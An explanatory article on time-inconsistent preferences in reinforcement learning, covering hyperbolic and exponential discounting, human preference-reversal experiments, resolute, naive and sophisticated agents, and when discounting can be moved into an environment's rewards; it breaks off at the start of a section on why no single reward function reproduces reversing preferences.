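# Time-inconsistent preferences in reinforcement learning environments, and AI advice to people whose preferences change

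## What are time-inconsistent preferences, and what is a reinforcement learning environment?

A person has time-inconsistent preferences when the plan they prefer today is no longer the one they prefer when the time comes to act, even though the options are the same and they have learned nothing new. For example, a smoker may plan to quit next month, then choose to keep smoking when next month arrives. Psychologists and economists usually explain this pattern by discounting, which means that people value a reward less the later it comes. The rate at which its value falls need not be steady. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. RL programs also discount later rewards, but almost always at a steady rate, which never produces this kind of change of mind. The usual RL theory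 therefore doesn't account for these changes in the people researchers want to apply it to, for instance when they build systems that infer what someone wants from what that person does.

Suppose a person can have either a reward of 10 on day 10 or a larger reward of 12 on day 11. On day 0, the person plans to wait for the 12, because one extra day seems short when both rewards are at least ten days away. On day 10, the 10 is available immediately and the extra day seems long, so the person takes the 10. This is a preference reversal, a change in how someone ranks two dated rewards that is due only to the passage of time. It helps to treat the person on each day as a separate self with that day's preferences. The day 0 self and the day 10 self disagree about which reward to take, even though they agree on all the facts.

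### Agents, environments and histories

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) set out RL in a very general form. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number). The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to that time. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, for every history and every next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

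The reward can depend on more than the agent's latest action. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a diner eats either pizza or pasta each evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same dish twice in a row. The value of pizza tonight therefore depends on what the diner ate last night.

An agent compares policies by their expected return, which is the sum of the rewards it expects, each multiplied by a weight from the discount function. Only the proportions between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If all the weights are 1, the agent adds up its rewards, and the sum may be infinite when rewards never stop. This is one reason to discount. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) mentions others that have little to do with anyone's preferences, including uncertainty about when a task will end and the errors and noise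 that distant rewards bring into a learning algorithm. So the discount factor in an RL program is often an engineering choice and doesn't necessarily describe how anyone values time.

Most work in RL uses a special case of this setting, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward also depends only on the current state and action, which makes it a Markov reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that RL researchers use "model" to mean the rule for the next state together with the reward function.

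The pizza eater does not fit an MDP whose only state is "dinner time", but the rewards become Markov if the state includes last night's dish. Any environment can be made Markov this way, since the state can record whatever part of the history matters. At worst, the state must record the entire history, and then no state ever occurs twice.

The choice between 10 and 12 forms a small MDP, with one state for each day from 0 to 11 and an end state. On days 0 to 9 the person can only let the day pass, for a reward of 0. The only decision comes on day 10, when the person chooses between "take", which gives a reward of 10 and ends the process, and "wait", which gives 0 and leads to day 11, when the person receives 12 and the process ends. The rewards are the same for everyone, and the reversal comes entirely from the weights.

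### Three discount functions

Let t be the number of days between judging a reward and receiving it. Exponential discounting gives the reward the weight gᵗ, where g is a number between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives an immediate reward the weight 1 and a reward t days away the weight b·dᵗ, with b and d between 0 and 1. The factor b reduces the weight of every delayed reward by the same proportion, however long the delay.

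With k = 1 per day, the person on day 0 values the reward of 10 at 10/11 = 0.909 and the reward of 12 at 12/12 = 1.000, and so plans to wait for the 12. On day 10, the 10 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 12 is still a day away and counts for only 12/2 = 6, so the person now prefers the 10. Quasi-hyperbolic weights with b = 0.5 and d = 1 produce the same reversal. Exponential weights do not produce it for any value of g.

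| Discount function | Day 0: value of the 10 | Day 0: value of the 12 | Day 10: value of the 10 | Day 10: value of the 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 10 | 6 | plans to wait, then takes the 10 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.5, d = 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 | plans to wait, then takes the 10 |
| Exponential, g = 0.9 | 3.49 | 3.77 | 10 | 10.8 | waits, as planned |
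| Exponential, g = 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 10 | 9.6 | takes the 10, as planned |

The reason is how the weight on day 11 compares with the weight on day 10. The later reward is 1.2 times the earlier one, so waiting is better exactly when the weight on day 11 is more than 10/12, or 0.833, of the weight on day 10. Under exponential discounting, that ratio is always g, even as the two days get closer. *Decoupling Time and Risk* uses this property to single out the exponential family: an extra delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion whenever the delay begins. An exponential discounter with g above 0.833 therefore always prefers to wait, and one with g below 0.833 always prefers to take the 10. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the ratio falls from 11/12 = 0.917 on day 0 to 1/2 on day 10, so the preference switches from waiting to taking the 10 when the ratio crosses 0.833.

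On day 6, the hyperbolic person values both rewards at exactly 2. From day 7 on, they prefer the 10, three days before they can take it. The quasi-hyperbolic person still prefers to wait through day 9, when the 10 is worth 5 to them and the later reward is worth 6. They switch only on day 10, when the 10 becomes immediate. Both functions predict the same choice, but they place the change of mind at different times, which matters to anyone who wants to reach the person while they still favour waiting.

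A k of 1 per day makes the sums easy, but it is very steep, since it halves the value of a reward one day away. The reversal also happens at lower values of k. On day 0, the hyperbolic person prefers the 12 for every k, and on day 10, they prefer the 10 for every k above 0.2.

### The evidence that people reverse

Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994), in *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice between Delayed Outcomes*, offered subjects hypothetical choices between a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one ($20 or $50, $100 or $250, and $500 or $1,250). When subjects chose the smaller sum, adding the same delay to both sums led them to switch to the larger one, which an exponential discounter would not do.

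The experimenters also measured the delays at which subjects' preferences switched, and the simple hyperbola fits these results less well. At the switching point the two discounted values are equal. If the smaller sum is s days away and the larger one l days away, the hyperbolic formula gives the straight line l = 2.5s + 1.5/k for all three pairs, because the larger sum is always 2.5 times the smaller. For most individual subjects the measured points curved away from a straight line, which counts against the exponential formula too, since it also predicts a straight line. The intercept rose with the size of the sums, so people seem to discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, and a single k per person is not enough. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, still found that hyperbola-like curves described the choices of individual young adults better than exponential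 ones. The formula 1/(1+kt) is best treated as a simple curve with roughly the right shape.

Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found that 34 of 36 subjects switched from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both rewards shrank.

A much larger survey, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower figure. It collected hypothetical choices from 13,629 people in 61 countries, with amounts scaled to local incomes. An American participant first chose between 500 dollars now and 550 in a year. Those who took the 500 were then offered 600 in a year and, if they still refused, 750. Later in the questionnaire, everyone chose between a smaller sum in 12 months and a larger one in 24. People counted as present-biased if they discounted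 less over the later year than over the first. Every country had some people who did. At least one anomaly of some kind appeared in 54% of participants. Present bias was one of the four main anomalies, whose rates ranged from 13.8% to 40.1%, so the people who showed it on this test were a large minority.

Differences in test design probably explain much of the gap between 34 in 36 and a minority. A test with one pair of sums and one shift in time detects a reversal only in people whose switching point lies between the two dates. Testing the running example's hyperbolic person on days 7 and 10 would show no reversal, because that person prefers the 10 on both days.

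A more serious limit is that Ruggeri and colleagues asked people about near and far rewards on a single occasion, while time inconsistency is defined by the same person's answers at two different times. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) reports longitudinal tests, in which respondents chose at least twice, but these are harder to run than a questionnaire. Even a true reversal can have causes other than the discount function, such as doubt that the later reward will arrive. It seems safe to say that many people reverse their preferences in experiments, but how many do so in daily life, and why, is much less settled.

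### Discounts that slide, age or depend on history

The three functions above are sliding discounts because they depend only on the delay from the present, so the whole curve moves forward with the person. Describing other discounts requires two dates. Let w(s, u) be the weight that the self on day s puts on a reward on day u. The discount is sliding if w(s, u) depends only on the difference u − s. A discount is time consistent if a plan judged best now is still judged best when the time comes to act on it. Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only sliding discount that is time consistent.

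An age-dependent discount can change with the time at which the agent evaluates its future. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents who discount exponentially at every moment, but with a factor that changes from one moment to the next. Such an agent can reverse its preferences. As the exponential rows of the table show, someone who uses g = 0.9 on day 0 and g = 0.8 on day 10 plans to wait, but then takes the 10. With the factors swapped, they plan to take the 10, but then wait. We would expect this second reversal if people grow more patient as they age, which is the reason both Gan and colleagues and Lattimore and Hutter give for studying such discounts. An age-dependent discount need not cause a reversal, though. An agent who counts every reward in full up to a fixed date, and nothing after it, never changes its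 ranking of the rewards still to come.

With a history-dependent discount, the weights depend on past events as well as the date. Suppose a person has k = 0.1 in ordinary weeks and k = 1 in a week when an unexpected bill arrives. On day 10 after a quiet week, the 12 is worth 12/1.1 = 10.9, so the person waits. After a bill, the same 12 on the same day is worth 6, so they take the 10. This is not a preference reversal as defined above, because the ranking changed in response to an event and not through the passage of time alone. The person's day-0 self may still regret the choice just as much. White (2017) and Pitis (2019) studied a related idea in RL, discount factors that vary with the state. In people, Ruggeri and colleagues found much stronger discounting where inflation was very high. They compared different people in different countries, so their data suggest but do not show that one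 person's discount would change with circumstances.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

A discount function describes how each of an agent's selves ranks the future, but not what the agent will do when those selves disagree. The agent could sensibly act in more than one way, and Skalse and Abate (2024) define three in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

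A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. In the example, it decides on day 0 to wait, resists the temptation to take the 10 on day 10, and gets the 12.

A naive agent re-plans at every step and fully expects its later selves to follow the current plan. It too decides on day 0 to wait, but then takes the 10.

A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses its best response. It knows on day 0 that it will take the 10 on day 10, and it does. Its policy is an equilibrium policy, meaning that no self gains by deviating from it, given what all later selves will do.

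In the bare example, the naive and the sophisticated agent act alike. They behave differently once an early self has a decision to make. Suppose that on day 0 the person can buy a commitment device that removes the option of taking the 10. The sophisticated agent will pay up to 0.09 for it, the difference between 1.000 and 0.909. The naive agent will pay nothing, because it does not expect to take the 10.

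In an example from Skalse and Abate, resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all act differently. Buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 per step, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, while the naive agent buys it and then goes home. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home after buying the membership, so it doesn't buy one.

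Naivety can lead to far greater losses than a wasted membership fee. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent may cash in once, whenever it chooses, for a reward that grows the longer it waits. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and so on towards 1. Suppose a naive agent values rewards at the current step and the next in full, and ignores all later ones. At every step it prefers to cash in at the next one, so it never cashes in and receives nothing.

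Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the three kinds of agent coincide with each other and with the usual optimal agent. They leave open which of the three best fits human behaviour.

### The question

An ordinary agent here means one with no discount function of its own. Its weights are all 1, so it adds up expected rewards. Lattimore and Hutter report a suggestion by Legg and Hutter that RL can do without an explicit discount, because preferences about early and late rewards can be built into the rewards the environment gives. This is easy to do for the day-0 self in the running example. The days and actions stay the same, but the environment gives a reward of 0.909 on day 10 or 1.000 on day 11. An ordinary agent in this new environment prefers waiting to taking by the same margin as the hyperbolic person does on day 0.

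Given an environment and a discounting agent, is there another environment in which an ordinary agent, with no such discount, has the same preferences at every time? The new environment must keep the same actions and observations, but it may change the rewards in any way, including making them depend on the whole history. To absorb the discount completely, it must make the ordinary agent rank the policies still open to it after every history exactly as the discounting agent ranks them at that point, and not just take the same actions. For example, the ordinary agent must rank the 12 first on day 0 and the 10 first on day 10, as the person does.

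## When can discounting be moved out of the agent and into the environment?

The proposal to drop the discount comes from an attempt to measure machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, score an agent by the reward it collects across a wide range of environments, and the score depends on how much early rewards count compared with late ones. They illustrate this with two agents in a task where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. One agent chooses at random forever. The other chooses the action with reward 0 for 100 rounds, then the action with reward 1 until round 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent does better over the first 100 rounds, the other agent does better over the next few thousand, and in the long run both average the same reward per round. A discount factor doesn't settle which agent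 is better, because the tester still has to choose the factor.

Legg and Hutter (2007) add in *Universal Intelligence* that any fixed discount factor makes an agent too short-sighted for some tasks. With a factor of 0.95, for example, an agent plans about 20 steps ahead (1 / (1 − 0.95)), and some tasks require planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

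In Legg and Hutter's account, discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets how much early rewards count relative to late ones. They get both effects by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which they call reward-summable. The agent then maximises the undiscounted expected sum of rewards, and any preference for early rewards is already in the rewards themselves.

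Legg and Hutter argue that a universe contains no rewards until something interprets its state as good or bad for a particular agent, as pain does when a person touches something hot. The limit applies to this interpretation, which they treat as part of the environment only for convenience. This is their reply to the objection that a real universe need not satisfy such a limit. The same distinction matters when the agent is a person. Rewriting the rewards in the running example changes the numbers that describe how good the 10 and the 12 are for the person, but not the 10 or the 12 that the person can collect.

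Theorists have not agreed on one convention since then. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environments, while *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) includes an exponential discount factor in the agent's return.

### Weighting the rewards

Let d_t be the weight that a given agent's day-0 self puts on a reward at time t. We can move this discounting into the environment by replacing each reward r_t with d_t·r_t and keeping the actions, observations and probabilities the same.

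An ordinary agent in the new environment values a policy at the expected sum of d_t·r_t. The discounting agent in the old environment values the same policy at exactly the same sum. This holds for every policy, including policies that react to the history or choose at random, because nothing in the argument depends on how the policy produced the rewards. The ordinary agent therefore ranks all policies as the day-0 self does, and by the same margins. The environment can always apply the right weight because its rewards may depend on the history, and the length of the history gives the time. (The same multiplication works for the day-0 self if the weights depend on what has happened as well.)

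For an agent with a built-in exponential discount factor g, the new reward should be d_t·r_t/gᵗ. The agent multiplies this by gᵗ when it computes its return, which leaves d_t·r_t.

In the running example, the weighting gives an ordinary agent the rewards already described, 0.909 on day 10 and 1.000 on day 11. These rewards satisfy Legg and Hutter's limit because the person collects only one of them. An agent that keeps a discount factor of 0.9 needs rewards of 2.61 and 3.19 instead.

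On day 10, the ordinary agent still compares 0.909 with 1.000 and waits, as the resolute agent does, but the person now takes the reward of 10. If we used the day-10 self's weights instead, the rewards would be 10 and 6. The ordinary agent would then agree with the person on day 10, but on day 0, when the person plans to wait, it would already prefer the reward of 10. The designer therefore has to choose which self's ranking the multiplication reproduces.

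### Which discounts suit every self

Some discounts do not force this choice. Lattimore and Hutter characterise them completely in their Theorem 13. Write w(s, u), as before, for the weight that the self on day s puts on a reward on day u. The discount is time consistent exactly when, for every day s, there is a number a_s such that

w(s, u) = a_s · w(0, u) for every day u from s onwards.

Each later self must weight the remaining days in the same proportions as the first self does.

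Proportional weights are enough for consistency. On day s, all the policies under comparison share the same past, so only rewards from day s onwards matter. If the day-s self's weights on those rewards are a_s times the first self's weights, then it values every policy at a_s times the value the first self gives to that part of the future, so both selves rank the policies the same way.

The other direction uses a choice between two dated rewards, much like the running example. For any two future days, we can choose a reward on each so that the first self is indifferent between them. If the discount is consistent, a later self must be indifferent too. Otherwise, we could slightly increase the reward that the later self likes less, and the first self would prefer that reward while the later self still preferred the other. Since both selves are indifferent between the same two rewards, the ratio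 of one day's weight to the other's must be the same for both selves. The later self's weights on days 10 and 11 are therefore the same multiple of the first self's weights, and the same is true of days 11 and 12. Because day 11 belongs to both pairs, one multiple applies to all three days, and repeating the argument extends it to all later days.

With k = 1, the person on day 0 is indifferent between 10 on day 10 and 10.91 on day 11. On day 10, they are indifferent between 10 that day and 20 on day 11. Any day-11 reward between 10.91 and 20, including the 12, therefore produces a reversal. The proof shows that every inconsistent discount leaves a gap like this for some pair of days.

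The table follows the ratio through time. The last row describes an ordinary agent in the environment with rewards of 0.909 and 1.000.

| Who evaluates | Weight on day 10 divided by weight on day 11 | Day-11 reward worth as much as 10 on day 10 | Ranking of the 10 and the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on day 0 | 12/11 = 1.09 | 10.91 | 12 first |
| Person on day 5 | 7/6 = 1.17 | 11.67 | 12 first |
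| Person on day 6 | 6/5 = 1.20 | 12.00 | equal |
| Person on day 7 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 12.50 | 10 first |
| Person on day 10 | 2 | 20.00 | 10 first |
| Ordinary agent on any day | 12/11 = 1.09 | 10.91 | 12 first |

The ordinary agent agrees with the person up to day 5 only because the later reward is 12. If it were 11, the person would already be indifferent on day 1 and would prefer the reward of 10 from day 2 onward. If it were 25, the person would prefer the later reward on every day, and the weighted rewards would suit every self even though the discount is inconsistent. An inconsistent discount is therefore harmless in some environments, but weighting the rewards serves every self in every environment if and only if the discount is time consistent.

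Strotz's result about sliding discounts follows in a few lines. Write D(t) for the weight that a sliding discount puts on a reward t days away. A reward on day u is u days away on day 0 and u − 1 days away on day 1. If the discount is consistent, the day-1 self's weights must be a fixed multiple of the day-0 self's weights:

D(u − 1) = a · D(u) for every u from 1 onwards.

Each extra day of delay therefore divides the weight by a. If we set D(0) = 1 and g = 1/a, then D(1) = g, D(2) = g², and D(t) = gᵗ. This is exponential discounting, the only sliding discount that satisfies the condition.

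Many more discounts are consistent if the discount doesn't have to slide forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter show how to construct all of them from lists of weights for calendar dates. Any list works, as long as each self uses the part that lies ahead of it. For example, if the weight for day u is 1/(1+u), the weights on day 0 are the hyperbolic ones from the running example. On day 10, the weights for days 10 and 11 are still 1/11 and 1/12, so the person still prefers the 12. The preference reverses when the curve instead moves forward with the person and its steep part reaches the 10.

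This also distinguishes two ways people could become more patient with age. Suppose a person's daily discount factor is 0.8 until day 10 and 0.9 afterwards. If every self applies 0.8 to the days before day 10 and 0.9 to the days after it, they all agree that a delay from day 10 to day 11 reduces a reward's value by 10%, and they all prefer the 12. The designer can move this discount into the rewards without losing anything. If instead each self applies its current factor to its whole future, the person's preference reverses, as in the earlier example with changing factors.

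### The costs of rewriting the rewards

Even for a consistent discount, the new environment can be awkward to use, partly because weighted totals can be infinite. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, although very slowly (after a million days it is only about 14). If one person receives 1 every day forever and another receives 2, both weighted totals are infinite, so the plain sum can't rank the better life above the worse one. The hyperbolic agent had this problem before its environment was rewritten, but a rewritten environment with an infinite total can't meet Legg and Hutter's limit.

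There are two common remedies. Lattimore and Hutter consider only environments in which the value still to come shrinks to zero over time. They also suggest replacing the weights with 1/(1+kt) raised to a power slightly above 1, which gives a similar curve with a finite sum. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that any power above 1 keeps the value finite whenever rewards have an upper limit. With a power of 1 or less, the value is infinite if rewards always stay above some positive amount.

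Another difficulty is that if the agent keeps an exponential discount factor, the rewards must eventually grow enormously, because an exponential curve drops far below a hyperbolic one. With g = 0.9 and k = 1, the multiplier for the reward at step t is 1/(1+t) divided by 0.9ᵗ. It falls to about 0.26 around step 8, climbs back above 1 at step 34, and reaches about 373 at step 100 and 7 million at step 200. In a learning program, a small error in the estimated probability of reaching step 200 then becomes an enormous error in the estimated reward, though the growth is harmless in theory. Such large multipliers also break the assumption, which both Lattimore and Hutter and Legg and Hutter make, that each reward lies between 0 and 1.

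The rewriting also changes what the agent can learn from, because its rewards are part of the history. If a lever gave a reward of 1 at every pull in the old environment, it might give 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 in the new one. An agent that knows the weights can divide them out and recover the old rewards, so it can still follow any policy it could follow before. An agent that has to learn from experience may instead infer that the lever is wearing out. The designer can avoid this by including the time in the state, which makes the rewards Markov again but gives the agent many more states to learn about.

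Dividing out the weights fails if a weight is zero. Suppose the first self puts no weight on day 1, but the reward on day 1 reveals which of two levers will give a reward on day 2. Multiplying by that weight makes the day 1 reward always 0, so the agent can no longer tell which lever to pull. The designer would have to add the missing information to the observations, but the question allows changes only to the rewards.

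Lattimore and Hutter see a trade-off in dropping the discount. Rewards that depend on the whole history can express far more complicated preferences about time than any table of weights can, but an explicit discount lets the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

### When a discount is nearly consistent

The condition in Theorem 13 is exact, so a rounding error in a single weight is enough to violate it. Lattimore and Hutter therefore ask how much harm a small inconsistency can do. They measure the harm as regret, which is how much the first self loses, by its own weights, when the agent re-plans at every step as a naive agent does instead of following the first self's best plan. An ordinary agent follows that same best plan in the environment with weighted rewards.

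To compare two selves, take the later one's starting date and add up the differences between their weights on all dates from then on, ignoring signs. Call the result D(j, k) for the selves at steps j and k, and number the steps from 1. Let T be a step by which the first self expects no more than a small amount e of value to remain under its best plan. Theorem 15 then gives

regret ≤ e + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T).

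For instance, suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Every self uses the weights 0.9ᵗ for the calendar steps but rounds them differently, so any two selves' weights differ by at most 0.000001 on each step. By the bound, the first self's regret is then below 0.005, while its total return can be as high as 9. Lattimore and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about programs that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Cutting off a consistent discount can make it inconsistent, but the loss is small if the program plans far enough ahead.

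The bound depends on the scale of each self's weights, even though rescaling them doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Suppose each self in the same example gives its current step a weight of 1 and then multiplies by 0.9 for each step of delay. Every choice stays the same and the regret is 0, but in a long episode neighbouring selves are now almost 1 apart, so the bound rises by nearly 1 at each step. The bound is informative only when all the selves' weights are on a common scale, as they are with calendar dates.

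Small disagreements between selves can also add up. Lattimore and Hutter describe a case where each self ignores the reward at its own step and puts the same small weight on every later step up to a cut-off. The agent can start a steady stream of rewards just below 1, or wait and start a slightly better stream later. Each self prefers to start at the next step, so the agent keeps delaying until almost the end and collects only one reward. Any two selves differ by only one small weight on the steps they share, yet the regret comes close to the theoretical maximum. For large inconsistencies, they suggest treating the selves as players in a game, which can reduce the regret considerably.

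Theorem 15 measures all losses by the first self's weights. It bounds how much the first self loses when later selves re-plan, but not how much a later self loses when a designer holds it to the first self's plan.

### An episode that ends at random

The environment can also include a discount while leaving the 10 and the 12 unchanged, because later rewards are worth less if they may never arrive. The person may die first, or whoever promised the reward may break the promise. If an episode has a chance of 1 − g of ending at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability gᵗ. An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting in this environment gives every policy the same value as an agent with discount factor g would if the episode had no such chance of ending.

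Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, extend this to hyperbolic discounting, using a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998. The hazard rate, λ, is the rate at which the episode tends to end. If λ is constant and known, the probability of surviving for t days is e^(−λt), which is an exponential curve with g = e^(−λ). Sozou considered an agent that knows the rate is constant but doesn't know what it is. The agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). To find the overall probability of survival, we average e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

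S(t) = ∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards. The result is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, and k is now the average hazard rate. The curve flattens because an episode with a high hazard rate is likely to end early. An episode that has lasted for a long time probably has a low rate, so one more day adds little risk.

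An environment can reproduce this by ending episodes at random. At the start of each episode it draws λ from the exponential distribution and keeps it hidden from the agent, and at each step the episode continues with probability e^(−λ). Fedus and colleagues show that, at the start of an episode, an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting assigns every policy the same value as a hyperbolic discounter would in an environment without this risk. In the running example, the person reaches day 10 with probability 1/11 and day 11 with probability 1/12, so the expected rewards calculated on day 0 are 0.909 and 1.000, as before.

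By day 10, however, the person has learned something. They have survived for ten days, which is much more likely if the hazard rate is low. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the original density by the probability of surviving for s days:

(1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λs), which is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)).

This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + ks). Schultheis and colleagues give the same update for a wider family of beliefs. From day s, then, the weight on a reward t days away is

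1 / (1 + kt/(1 + ks)).

With k = 1, the average hazard rate falls from 1 on day 0 to 1/11 on day 10. On day 10, the probability of surviving one more day is 11/12, so the reward of 12 is worth 12 × 11/12 = 11. This is more than 10, so the person waits, as planned.

| | Day 0: value of the 10 | Day 0: value of the 12 | Day 10: value of the 10 | Day 10: value of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hyperbolic person | 0.909 | 1.000 | 10 | 6 |
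| Ordinary agent, weighted rewards | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary agent, random ending | 0.909 | 1.000 | 10 | 11 |

The random ending reproduces the discount curve but not the inconsistency. Theorem 13 explains why a different prior would not help. Let S(u) be the probability that the episode lasts until day u. If the episode is still running on day s, the agent weights a reward on day u by S(u)/S(s). S(s) is the same for all future days, so the weights on day s are a multiple of the weights on day 0, whatever the shape of S. A random ending therefore always produces a consistent discount, as long as the agent's actions don't affect when the episode ends and the agent updates its beliefs correctly. In the table, both day-10 values under the random ending are 11 times the day-0 values.

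If the environment drew a new hazard rate λ each day from the same distribution, the person would learn nothing about future rates by surviving. With k = 1, the probability of surviving any given day would be 1/2, and the probability of surviving t days would be (1/2)ᵗ. Without the learning, discounting would be exponential rather than hyperbolic, and the person would prefer the 10 on day 0 and on day 10.

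This limits what the hazard account can explain about people. Fedus and colleagues introduce it with a stranger who offers 1 million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the same two sums are 365 and 366 days away, many would choose the larger one, because a stranger who has kept the promise for a year is unlikely to break it the next day. This justifies giving different answers when both questions are asked today. But once the stranger has kept the promise for a year, the same reasoning supports waiting one more day. Someone who waits for a year and then takes the million is treating the stranger as no more trustworthy than at the start. The hazard account can describe this person only if they fail to update, which is a property of the agent and not of the environment.

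### Policies that need a clock

The random ending also creates a practical problem, because an agent's best action can now depend on how long it has survived, even when everything else is the same. Suppose that on each day the episode continues, the person might receive a new offer of 10 now or 12 tomorrow. With k = 1, the chance of surviving from day 0 to day 1 is 1/2, so the person should take the 10. By day 4 the two options are equally good, and from day 5 on the person should wait. A policy can't make this switch unless its input includes the day as well as the offer.

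An agent with exponential discounting doesn't need to track elapsed time, because each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. This is one reason standard RL methods can search for a single rule that maps each state to an action. With any other discount curve, the proportion changes. As *Decoupling Time and Risk* points out, for k = 1 the hyperbolic weight falls by half over the first step but by only one eleventh over the tenth. Schultheis and colleagues therefore make both the value of a state and the best action depend on time. They derive an equation for the best policy in continuous time and solve it approximately with a neural network.

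They tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, a person receives a steady income and can either spend it for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest later. The computed policy spends at first and switches to investing once the risk of an early end has fallen. In the second, a point moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. The point goes to the small reward first and later leaves for the larger one. Under an exponential discount, the values stay constant over time and neither switch appears.

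Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but they differ from the reversal in the running example. The simulated agents become more patient, while the person in the example becomes less so. More importantly, the agents' best policy at time 0 already includes the switch from spending to investing, and no later self wants to change it. The agent's response to an offer with a fixed delay, such as 10 now or 12 tomorrow, changes over time, but its ranking of two rewards with fixed dates stays the same.

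Fedus and colleagues had taken an approach that doesn't use a clock. It relies on the fact that a hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones. If we average γ^(kt) over all values of γ between 0 and 1, we get 1/(1 + kt). A program can therefore use standard methods to learn exponentially discounted values for many discount factors at once, then combine them into an approximately hyperbolic value.

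They first tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, but a hidden hazard can end the episode on the way. With k = 0.05, the hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single exponential factor they tried, 0.975, had an error of 0.566, although it still picked the best path. The advantage depended on knowing the distribution of the hazard rate. When the true rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic error was 0.235 and the exponential error was 0.266. Pathworld is also an unusually favourable test, because the agent makes only one decision, at the start, and no later self can revise it.

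They then added the method to Rainbow, an established program for learning to play Atari games. The hyperbolic version scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. A second version learned values for the same range of discount factors but chose its actions with a single exponential factor, and it did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came mainly from learning about several time horizons at once. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence that acting on a hyperbolic discount is itself useful.

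Without a clock, an agent of this kind restarts its discount curve at every step. In the running example, it would value the 12 at 6 on day 10 and take the 10, as the naive person does. If the discount represents a hidden hazard, this is a mistake, because the agent ignores the fact that its survival is evidence about the hazard and gives up an option worth 11 for one worth 10.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects this with a separate decision rule for each time step. The method works backwards from a known final step and keeps the discount weights fixed to the time since the start. It needs a final step because the hyperbolic penalty for one more step of delay shrinks towards zero, and the usual proof that RL methods converge in endless tasks requires a penalty that doesn't. For endless tasks, the proposed approximation uses the chosen discount up to a planning horizon and exponential discounting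 after that, with a proven limit on the error. In a direct comparison, the version with time-dependent rules reached high returns sooner than the method of Fedus and colleagues and ended with better results. It also did better on Atari games.

The improvement comes from the agent pursuing, at every step, the objective it had at time 0. This also means the method doesn't reproduce a person who changes their mind. In the running example, the agent would reach day 10, still apply the weights 1/11 and 1/12, and wait for the reward of 12.

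## Why can no single reward function reproduce preferences that reverse?

Suppose a person plans on day 0 to wait for the 12, then takes the 10 on day 10. No single reward function can reproduce the person's rankings on both days. This is true even if the designer does more than multiply each reward by a weight. Rewards may depend on the whole history, but the rankings still can't both be reproduced by adding, for example, a bonus on day 10 for giving in or a small reward for each earlier day of patience.

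### The argument

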